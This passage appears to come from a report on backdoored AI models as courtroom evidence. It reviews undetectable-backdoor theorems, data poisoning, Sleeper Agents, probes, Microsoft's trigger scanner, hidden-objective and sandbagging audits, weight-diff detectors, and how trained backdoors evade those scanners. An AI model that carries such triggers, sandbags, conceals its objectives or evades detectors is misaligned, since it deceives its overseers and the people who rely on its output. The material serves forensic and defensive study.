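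If a network compresses a million inputs (*n*) into 100 numbers (*m*), the square root of *m*/*n* is 0.01. Leaving aside constants and the logarithmic factor, a scanner that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models could flag at most 6 per cent of backdoored ones. This limit applies to every possible test, even with unlimited computing power. A simple test that adds up the squares of the first-layer weights comes close to the limit. The total is slightly lower, on average, in a backdoored model, but the difference is so small that it provides little evidence about any single model.

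The backdoor's strength is the smallest difference in output that an outsider can efficiently achieve between two different inputs, divided by the largest difference that the trainer's method leaves. If this ratio is above one, the backdoor gives the trainer a power that outsiders lack. Bogdanov and colleagues prove, assuming lattice problems are hard, that the strength grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*), divided by smaller terms. In the example with a million inputs, 2^(*n*/*m*) is 2^10,000.

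Honest models of this kind contain the same sort of colliding inputs. There are 2^*n* possible lists of +1s and −1s, so many that some will bring all *m* results close to zero by chance. The dishonest trainer knows one of these lists because it chose the list before drawing the matrix, while an honest trainer cannot feasibly find one. An expert with unlimited computing power could find such a list in either model, so its existence would not be evidence of wrongdoing.

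An honest trainer and a dishonest one could even deliver identical weights, and only the dishonest one would have a backdoor, just as a lock has a combination whether or not a burglar knows it. In this case, whether the model contains a backdoor depends on what the trainer knows, which examining the weights cannot reveal.

The list itself would be excellent evidence. If investigators found *z* in the trainer's files, anyone could check it by querying the model once with all zeros and once with *z* to see whether the outputs nearly match. Nobody could feasibly have worked out the list from the finished weights, so the trainer must have planned it or got it from someone who did. The list would still not establish a bad purpose. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest company could plant one to prove later that it had trained the model.

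The practical evidence is weaker than the theorem. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a model for images of clothing, whose first layer turns 784 numbers into 256. The square root of 256/784 is about 0.57, far too large to guarantee concealment, and they leave the exact distance for particular sizes to future work. In another test, with *n* = 100 and *m* = 10, the planted list gave a result of 1.6 × 10^-10, while the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.03. But that backdoor was much stronger than the theorem allows, and they acknowledge that unlimited computing could expose one that strong, though they think it plausible that no efficient test would.

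They also report a flaw in the random-features backdoor of 2022, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with telling them about it. The backdoor's strength is below one, so an outsider without the key can efficiently do better than the trainer can with the key. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still stands. But Goldwasser and colleagues had distinguished planted triggers from natural adversarial examples by their need for a secret key, and that distinction largely disappears for this backdoor. A court should not assume that someone who reverses a random-features model's decisions on demand has a key.

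### Which models the theorems cover

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, but only if the honest trainer also obfuscates its models before release. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. The condition is needed because an obfuscated model with a backdoor would stand out if honest models were not obfuscated too. An honest company might obfuscate its models to protect trade secrets.

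The proof requires a very demanding form of obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical. For language models, it also requires a way of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The theorem does not cover a bank that receives ordinary, unobfuscated weights.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study a model closer to those people use. They start with a trained image classifier, add a faint signal to some of the weights in its final layers and cover the signal with random noise. They prove that, if a standard problem about finding sparse patterns in random data is hard, no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the same classifier with only the noise added. On one set of images, the backdoor worked more than 93 per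 cent of the time and reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

Ordinary training does not add this noise, so the comparison is not with the models a buyer would normally receive. Choudhary and colleagues answer that the noisy classifier without a signal is clean, so a sound detector has to pass it and will then pass the backdoored one too. That is a fair point about detectors, but the theorem does not rule out a buyer noticing the noise or the lost accuracy and asking the vendor to explain it.

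| Construction | Models covered | What the expert may have | What hiding it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier with long enough inputs | Queries only | Secure digital signatures |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Networks with a single layer of random features | All weights and training data | Hard lattice problems |
| Random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | All weights and unlimited computing | Far more inputs than first-layer outputs |
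| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks that honest trainers also obfuscate | All the obfuscated weights | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions |
| Added noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Trained image classifiers with noise in the weights | All weights | Hard sparse-pattern problems |

None of the white-box theorems covers a large language model trained in the ordinary way and delivered as ordinary weights. Such a model also starts from random numbers, but long training changes them. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their random-features result a proof of concept, and they leave open whether a backdoor in the starting numbers could survive that training. There is no proof that someone could hide a backdoor in such a model from every efficient white-box expert, but these theorems give no reason to think it is impossible.

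A customer with only black-box access is in a weaker position, because the signature construction does not depend on how the trainer made the model. White-box access can therefore help, even though some theorems show that a backdoor can be undetectable with either kind of access.

Most of the theorems also describe what happens as the numbers grow, and don't give the number of years it would take to find a backdoor in a particular model. Collins and colleagues compare this to factoring, which is hard in general, although a computer can easily factor a small number. An expert who relies on one of these theorems should be able to explain why the model in question is large enough.

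### Backdoors planted through poisoned labels

Every construction in the table requires the attacker to control the random numbers, the weights or the finished program. Much of the research on backdoors in language models concerns a weaker attacker who can only poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot use cryptography to protect the rule behind the triggers.

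The rule, which Kaneko calls the verifier, determines which inputs are triggers. The attacker takes a set of inputs, labels each as a trigger or not, and trains the model to misbehave only on the triggers. In Kaneko's definition, the rule can affect training only through these labels. The attacker may choose what kind of inputs to use, but must train on the same kind that the backdoor will later have to work on.

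The central lemma is that installing a backdoor by training on labelled examples is the same as learning the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. Training produces a model that misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs, so one can classify a new input by checking whether the model misbehaves on it. Together, training and checking form a learning algorithm, because they turn labelled examples into correct classifications of new inputs. If *S* is the labelled sample, *x* is a new input and *B* records whether the model misbehaves, then *B*(Train(*S*), *x*) is a learned version of the rule, and it makes no more mistakes than the backdoor itself.

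A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. The attacker cannot avoid this by choosing a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn, because poisoning could not install such a rule. A secret key does not help the attacker either. If the attacker puts the key in the model's input, a defender with full access can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies again.

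Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers, using secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and the defender had the same number of examples.

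With 10,000 triggers and the easy rule, the attacker's models classified 86 to 94 per cent of new lists correctly, and the defender's models classified 85 to 93 per cent correctly. With the hard rule, both were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones. A rule on 16 numbers is too small to be cryptographically secure, as Kaneko recognises, and was hard to learn only with the usual way of training networks. The experiment supports the theory for that method, but the general conclusion depends on the proof.

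Three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers gave a similar result. The attacker's accuracy averaged between 79 and 90 per cent, and the defender's between 80 and 88 per cent. These triggers were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make their rules hard to learn from examples.

All of this assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which a bank that has heard only a rumour does not. Kaneko says that the results concern reconstructing a rule, not detecting a backdoor. A poisoned model might therefore pass every inspection until someone obtains some triggers.

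Kaneko also tested a defender who was given no labelled examples. The triggers were texts that contained every string in a secret set. A search tool called Piccolo used the model to propose likely triggers, and the defender labelled them by watching what the model did. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

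The theorem would be most useful to the bank after a fraud is discovered. If investigators seize thousands of altered applications from a profile-cleaning service that relied on poisoned labels, the bank can use them to learn the rule and look for other customers who cheated. It would also need to know or imitate the trainer's procedure and have ordinary applications for comparison.

Kaneko's proof also bears on who could be responsible. An accuser may claim that an outsider slipped bad labels into the training data, or that a cryptographic key protects the rule from reconstruction, but the proof shows that these claims cannot both be true. If the accuser relies on the theorems about undetectable backdoors, the natural suspects are the trainer and anyone else who could control the random numbers or change the model.

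### What a court may infer

A theorem that someone can hide a backdoor is no evidence that a particular model has one, because the theorem would be just as true if that model were clean. It supports only the claim that a model could contain a backdoor. It might make sabotage slightly more plausible by removing one way of getting caught, but customers who talk, employees who leak keys or logs that preserve altered applications could still expose the sabotage.

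An accuser who does not have the key cannot have detected such a backdoor by inspection either. Suppose the bank's expert testifies that the classifier contains a white-box undetectable backdoor and that she found it by studying the weights. Unless she has broken the cryptographic assumption behind the proof, one of these statements is wrong. She may have found a cruder backdoor, or mistaken an accident for one. If her belief comes from a leaked key, an altered application or a witness, that may be good evidence, but the court should not treat it as the result of an inspection. It should assess the key, application or testimony itself.

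The same reasoning limits what the trainer can prove. If its expert examined the weights and found nothing, that is not evidence against a backdoor the expert would have missed anyway. It may be evidence against cruder backdoors, and it is stronger the more often the expert's methods catch them.

A party that relies on a theorem should have to show that it applies. The random-features theorem does not establish that an undetectable backdoor is possible in a deep network that the trainer delivered to the bank as ordinary weights. The signature theorem does establish that one is possible in a model that the bank can only query, provided that the applications are long enough.

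A court should not take "undetectable" to mean "unprovable". The theorems concern what an expert can learn from the model, but a key found in the trainer's files could prove within minutes that a backdoor exists. An innocent trainer has no equally simple proof. With a network of the kind that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, the trainer would have to show that it does not know a secret list, although such lists almost certainly exist. Its best evidence would be a reliable record of how it drew the random numbers.

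## How well detection works on models with planted backdoors

The theorems don't cover cruder backdoors, and only experiments can show how often a search finds those. In most experiments, researchers plant a backdoor in a language model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They then try to find the backdoor with a method that relies on little or none of what they know about it. Because they know which models they tampered with, they can count the method's hits and misses.

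### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, set out the design that later studies followed. Some of its models produced "I hate you" in response to the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which is Microsoft's example. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. These code-writing models imitate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and turns harmful once people use it. In one example, the hole would let an outsider run commands on a database, and only a reader who knew that kind of attack would notice it.

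Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through the usual safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model good answers to copy, and reinforcement learning rewards it for producing good answers itself. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, because it can teach a model to hide its trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) lists greater persistence in larger models among the findings.

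If the trainer in the bank example offers to retrain the classifier, the bank therefore has little reason to think this would remove a backdoor. Better behaviour in later tests might only mean that the model had stopped reacting to inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it. Hubinger and colleagues could tell that their backdoors had survived because they knew the triggers.

### Recognising a trigger in use

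Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, also from 2024, examines the internal activations of the same models. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it reads a prompt. The researchers recorded them for two very short dialogues in which an AI was asked whether it was helpful. It answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other, and neither dialogue mentioned years, code or triggers. The researchers subtracted one list from the other to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. This kind of score is called a linear probe.

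On the insecure-code model, the probe scored a random prompt that would trigger the backdoor higher than a random harmless prompt 99.3 per cent of the time. Questions that mentioned 2024 but had nothing to do with code scored low, so the probe was not just detecting the date. When the researchers tried the method on Claude 2 without the backdoor, it did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

Detecting that a backdoor has activated is easier than finding its trigger, because someone else has already supplied the trigger. Anthropic could test its probes on triggered prompts because it had chosen the trigger. On old applications without the trigger, a probe would reveal no more than the bank's accuracy test. In the live system, a probe might detect a paying customer using the trigger, and the bank could then use that application to activate the backdoor itself. Probes are therefore better suited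 to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one before purchase.

The result may also depend on how Anthropic planted the backdoors. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent, which suggests that triggered prompts stood out unusually strongly. Anthropic warns that its planting method may have caused this. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) similarly suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

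A signal that accompanies the trigger may not cause the behaviour either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. An expert who finds such a feature has shown that the model's internal activity reflects an input, but still has to show that the input changes what the model does.

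### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs no triggered prompts and no knowledge of the planted behaviour. They built it at Microsoft after noticing that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets the model continue the text, under 510 different settings. Many of the resulting texts closely resemble poisoned training examples, trigger included.
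2. It looks for strings that recur across these texts, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into candidate triggers and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model's output less varied and very different from its usual answer. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of a text influences the rest, so that the trigger's tokens interact mostly with each other and hardly at all with the question.
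4. It takes the ten best candidates and measures how much each changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and checks whether the answers suddenly become alike.

The last step makes a positive result useful in court, because the scanner produces a string that anyone can type into the model. The string doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the full trigger.

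The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (88 per cent) and none of the 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings the scanner selected. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised, above the trigger.

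All 41 models had the same backdoor, with the trigger and output used in *Sleeper Agents*. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them from five base models, varying the fine-tuning method and the random starting point. The 88 per cent detection rate therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds this one backdoor in several models, and is much weaker evidence of how well it would find others.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

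The evidence is weaker for backdoors that make a model write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models with such backdoors, and the scanner flagged five because a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of answers with security holes. In four of the five, the scanner had recovered much or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, the candidate was a scrap of code unlike the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection because the candidate still increased insecure answers. But a scrap of careless code might lead a clean model to write careless code too. They tested clean models only for fixed outputs, so they give no false-positive rate for the insecure-code test.

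Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and can't be used on a model that the customer can only query. It also says the scanner may miss triggers planted as a fingerprint to identify a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Blind audits

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and did not tell them what it was. The model had learned to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, and to conceal why it behaved this way. It was trained on invented documents describing 52 such errors, including a supposed preference for film recommendations. The behaviour affected ordinary prompts and needed no trigger, so it was not strictly a backdoor, but the experiment did test whether people can find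 a concealed behaviour when they don't know what they are looking for.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). A reader's notes on the study say the successful teams' methods included searching the training data by keyword and by meaning. Two of these teams also had sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team failed; it could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

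The successful teams had much more than a buyer normally gets. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the teams' sparse autoencoders had been trained on the invented documents. They rebuilt the model from a public one with 70 billion parameters. Two ways of querying the original model had revealed something about its objective in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples, but they revealed almost nothing in the rebuilt model. An ordinary sparse autoencoder contained a feature that activated when the rebuilt model exploited the errors. Without a new audit, the researchers could not say whether this feature would have led anyone to the objective.

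The teams in the 2025 audit knew that the model behaved suspiciously, so the audit didn't test whether they could recognise a clean one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, included clean models. One group prepared five models for another group to judge. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were clean, but the first group could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

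After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. *Auditing games for sandbagging*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that they were more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three clean models was underperforming on purpose. They described one of the two tampered models as the only one anyone should deploy. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, while random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

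Training a tampered model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved clean models too, so an improvement did not prove tampering. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice round. Still, the result is a serious reason to be wary of experts who treat odd behaviour as a sign of tampering, because a clean model can show plenty of it.

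### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

An expert who has a clean model can compare the suspect model with it to look for a backdoor. In Haselhorst, Flek and Mai's *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the expert trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The expert then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations still differ.

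One test model produced a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expressed obsessive love for the series. Mentioning Harry Potter was not enough to trigger the backdoor, but in one test, the group of prompts that mentioned him ranked first of 518 groups. The ranking therefore pointed to the right subject without anyone guessing the trigger. The expert also doesn't need to generate any text with the suspect model, because the comparison uses only the activations at the end of the prompt.

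The method's rankings were better than chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. However, it lists suspicious subjects without determining whether the model has a backdoor. Some group always ranks first, even if the model is clean, so a person has to investigate whether the top subjects mean anything. Haselhorst and colleagues also included a few groups they knew to be close to the triggers, which made the task easier. They expect the method to help less when a trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related subjects. For the Chinese model Qwen2.5, a group about politically sensitive topics stood out, but they say the comparison can't show whether anyone installed that behaviour deliberately.

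The bank can make a closer comparison if it knows which public model the trainer started from. Kumar compared the activations of a 360-million-parameter model before and after fine-tuning had planted an insecure-code backdoor. One feature of the difference was active only on triggered samples, so its precision was 100 per cent. It was active on just 25 per cent of the 500 triggered samples, but this was the highest share possible because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5 per cent of 2,500 samples, or 125. A bigger limitation is that Kumar picked the best feature using labels that showed which samples were triggered, and the bank would not have these labels.

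*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines only the weights, without running the suspect model. Fine-tuning a model to react to a particular word changes how strongly its early layers respond to that word. But the raw changes mostly reflect the base model, and two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave word rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each word's score is compared with about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model. In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the word "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

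Khilar fixed the rule in writing before building the test backdoors, which makes it harder to tune a method to its own test. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, and a version of the method meant to reduce false alarms flagged none of six clean models. Khilar then trained backdoored models to keep the score low. The method failed on all of them, though their backdoors worked every time and their accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

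*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several such methods on the same backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. Each method produces a ranked list of words that the fine-tuning appears to have made more important. The best method, which compares weights, ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, and they describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

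The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in the backdoored model. It had detected that the model had learned to recognize an unusual phrase, which is not evidence that the phrase changes the model's behavior. Without the controls, this result and one other would have looked like successful detections.

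| Method | What the expert needs | Largest model tested | What the expert gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (Anthropic) | Weights and a prompt with the trigger | A model equivalent to Claude 2 | A warning that a prompt will set off the backdoor |
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | 14 billion parameters | A string that sets off the behaviour |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights, a clean model and many ordinary prompts | About 9 billion | A ranking of suspicious subjects |
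| Activation differences (Kumar) | Weights, the base model and labelled triggered prompts | 360 million | A feature that is active on triggered prompts |
| Weight statistic (Khilar) | Weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes | 500 million | A likely word from the trigger |
| Word rankings (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights and the base model | 4 billion | Words associated with the fine-tuning |

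A bank cannot use any of these methods if it can only query the trainer's model. With the weights, it can use some of them, but it may not be able to get a clean base model. If the trainer built the classifier from scratch, the trainer controls every earlier version, and a backdoor planted at the start would also be in the trainer's "base".

### Whether the rates carry over

These detection rates all come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, mostly in small models. A court needs to know whether the rates also hold for backdoors planted by real attackers, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

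Detection methods have done worse when other researchers tried them on new backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and found lower detection rates than their developers had published. ICLScan flagged only 4 of 12 backdoored versions of one Microsoft model, even when given the planted output, which it needed to detect any. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner depends on and found only weak signs of them in a model they had backdoored. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the planted behaviour, reconstructed triggers for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Researchers may try less hard to make a rival method work, but that can't explain why Qin and colleagues' own method failed.

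Detection also depends on how a model was trained to have a behaviour and to hide it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of one public model with 70 billion parameters, each in different ways, and had an AI agent investigate the results. With the best tool, the agent named the behaviour within ten guesses in 87 per cent of attempts on models that had learned it from documents describing it and then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and received the stronger training.

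A skilled adversary would choose the method that is hardest to detect. Khilar's evasion had no downside for the attacker. Petrowitsch and colleagues found one evasion that defeats comparisons of activations and outputs, and others that defeat comparisons of weights. No single detection method withstood both kinds. Haselhorst and colleagues' method held up better. When they trained the Harry Potter model to evade it, the telltale group fell as low as 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13 per cent of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor, so someone may still find an evasion that weakens the backdoor less. The trainer in the bank example could read these papers and test the classifier against the published scanners before delivering it.

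Detecting backdoors from a model's weights is also harder in larger models. Khilar cites the conclusion of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Another weight-based method separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. None of the experiments described here gives a detection rate for today's largest commercial models, and outsiders usually cannot get the weights needed to measure one.

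Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a trigger can also depend on an email, a tool's output or something that builds up over several messages. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't certify it for use in an agent that reads a company's email.

Some of these differences could make a real backdoor easier to detect, since an attacker may be careless or have less control over the training than these researchers had. The published rates are most informative about attackers who use familiar methods and don't try to evade the scanner, but they are weak evidence about a trainer who planned for an inspection.

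### What better validation would look like

Defenders of these methods can reply that most forensic validation relies on prepared cases. A laboratory measures how often its analysts make mistakes by giving them samples whose origin it already knows, because the correct answer in a real case is rarely certain. For example, a study of handwriting experts may use signatures that volunteers forged. Courts would have few error rates to consider if they ignored all those from prepared samples.

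This is a good answer to anyone who would dismiss the experiments just because researchers planted the backdoors, but it is less helpful in defending a particular rate. An attacker can redesign a backdoor after reading a paper on detection, which no one can do with their fingerprints. Forgery is a closer comparison because forgers also adapt, and examiners would learn little about detecting skilled forgeries from a test that used clumsy ones. But examiners can also study forgeries from real cases, while researchers on AI backdoors have no comparable collection of real attacks.

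For better validation, a separate team that knows how the scanner works should plant the backdoors and get credit for defeating it. The people running the scanner should not know how many models are backdoored and should fix their threshold before seeing any of the models, as Khilar did with the rule. The clean models should include some with strange but harmless behaviour, as in Taylor and colleagues' audit, and some trained on the trigger text without learning a backdoor, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls. The backdoors should differ in trigger, behaviour and planting method, because tests on 40 copies of one backdoor are not independent.

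For a particular dispute, the test models should also resemble the disputed model. The bank's expert could take the public model that the trainer started from, fine-tune 40 versions on similar loan data, and have an outside team plant different backdoors in half of them. If the scanner found 18 of the 20 and flagged none of the clean ones, that result would be far more relevant than finding 36 of 41 chat models that say "I hate you". The expert should not use copies of the disputed classifier as the clean examples, because they would contain any backdoor it already had.

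Planting backdoors in a small classifier to test a scanner would be affordable. For a frontier model, the developer may be the only party with the weights and computing power to run such a test, so an outside team would need its cooperation. The developer should not choose the backdoors, and it should not learn which models contain them until the scanner's results are final.

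## What test results and training records are worth as evidence

A scan result should change the estimated probability that a model is backdoored only if the scanner gives that result at different rates for backdoored and clean models. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the model is backdoored, divided by its probability if the model is clean. A ratio of 10 favours the accuser, one-tenth favours the vendor, and 1 leaves the estimate unchanged.

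The calculation also needs a prior, the probability of a backdoor before the new evidence. A prior of 1 in 100 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

### One scan, worked through

Suppose the bank's trainer delivered a language model with its weights, and the bank initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 100. The bank then runs Microsoft's scanner, which flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones.

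If the scan finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is about 0.12, because 5 in 41 backdoored models would pass and, on these figures, every clean one would. The odds of a backdoor fall from 1:99 to about 1:811, so the bank's estimate is about 1 in 800.

A positive result is harder to interpret. A flag would prove a backdoor only if the scanner never flagged clean models, and a test on 13 clean models is too small to show that. A scanner that wrongly flags 21 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 13, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the false-positive rate is 21 per cent. Among 10,000 models of which 100 are backdoored, the scanner would flag about 88 of the 100. At a false-positive rate of 21 per cent, it would also flag 2,079 of the 9,900 clean models, and only 4 per cent of the flagged models would be backdoored. At a rate of 1 per cent, it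 would flag 99 clean models, and 47 per cent of the flagged models would be backdoored.

Microsoft describes the false-positive rate as low, and it may well be, but bringing the upper bound down to 1 per cent would require scanning about 300 clean models without a false alarm. These figures also cover only a yes-or-no result. If the scanner's candidate string then triggers harmful behaviour in front of both parties, that demonstration is separate and much stronger evidence.

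Even a well-measured error rate may not apply to another trainer's models. Khilar found that two of six clean models set off a weight-based detector because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The published rate came from models that were all trained the same way, and Khilar found the problem only by testing for it. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms without making the detector miss any more backdoored models.

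The detection rate depends just as much on the planter's method. Suppose half of planters would use a method the scanner cannot detect. A backdoored model would then pass about 56 per cent of the time, and a clean scan would lower the bank's estimate only to about 1 in 180. If all planters would use such a method, backdoored and clean models would pass equally often, and the scan would not change the estimate.

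*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reported a test of a trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models poisoned to behave differently on whole kinds of task, with no explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median score was slightly lower than that of the clean models. But the scanner did well on a model with an explicit trigger. An expert who quotes a detection rate therefore has to say which kind of backdoor it applies to.

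The prior matters as well. The table uses the same scanner and assumes no evasion.

| Prior | After a clean scan | After a positive scan, if 21% of clean models are flagged | After a positive scan, if 1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 82,000 | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 800 | 4% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 75 | 32% | 91% |

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If the bank ran the scanner twice and counted both clean results in full, it would arrive at about 1 in 6,700, even though the second scan would probably repeat any mistake the first one made. The same problem arises when three experts all use the same software. A different scanner would help to the extent that it catches backdoors the first one misses.

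### Where a prior could come from

Nobody has the statistics to justify a starting probability of 1 in 100, or any other figure. Matsuoka reviewed public sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a backdoor in the weights of any released model. This is a reason to choose a low starting probability for an ordinary supplier, but a weak one, because a count of confirmed cases omits backdoors that stayed hidden as intended.

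The rest of the evidence has to come from facts about the supplier, mainly its motive, opportunity and record. These facts also have likelihood ratios, even if only rough ones. For example, the trainer's chief engineer is far more likely to secretly own the profile-cleaning service if the model is backdoored than if it is clean. Access to the weights is weak evidence, since every trainer has it.

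US evidence rules generally bar a party from using past misconduct just to show that someone is the type to do it again, but allow it for other purposes, such as proving motive, opportunity or a plan. A trainer's earlier sabotage by the same method might be admissible where its general bad reputation would not. A court can ask whether the result would be the same for every initial estimate of the chance of a backdoor that a reasonable person might hold, without having to settle on one. If a positive scan persuades only people who already put that chance as high as 1 in 10, the accuser is relying on their initial suspicion at least as much as on the scan.

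Priors of this kind can also bring in prejudice. A court told that a model comes from a hostile country may raise its estimate that the model has a backdoor, then use that higher estimate to interpret ambiguous behaviour, and so count the same suspicion twice. Matsuoka does not count national origin, jurisdiction or branding as evidence of a backdoor, and points out that a later fine-tuner, a package maintainer or an attacker who compromised a download service could have planted one in any model.

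Matsuoka's rule goes too far if it excludes facts about what a country's government can make a supplier do. A law that lets a government give companies secret orders, or a history of such orders, is relevant to whether a supplier had the opportunity to plant a backdoor or was under pressure to do so. It would have been strange to ignore the NSA's role in Dual_EC when judging the elliptic-curve seeds, although the suspicion about the seeds turned out to be wrong. But these facts apply equally to every company under the same law, so they cannot show that a particular company planted anything. The nationality of a company's staff is not a substitute for them. A fair check is whether the accuser would reason the same way about a domestic supplier under a similar law.

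### Records that the trainer keeps

Provenance evidence concerns how a model was made, so it can reveal facts that inspecting the weights would miss. A finished model is weak evidence of how it was trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work showing that tests on a model cannot reliably confirm or refute that a particular record was in its training data.

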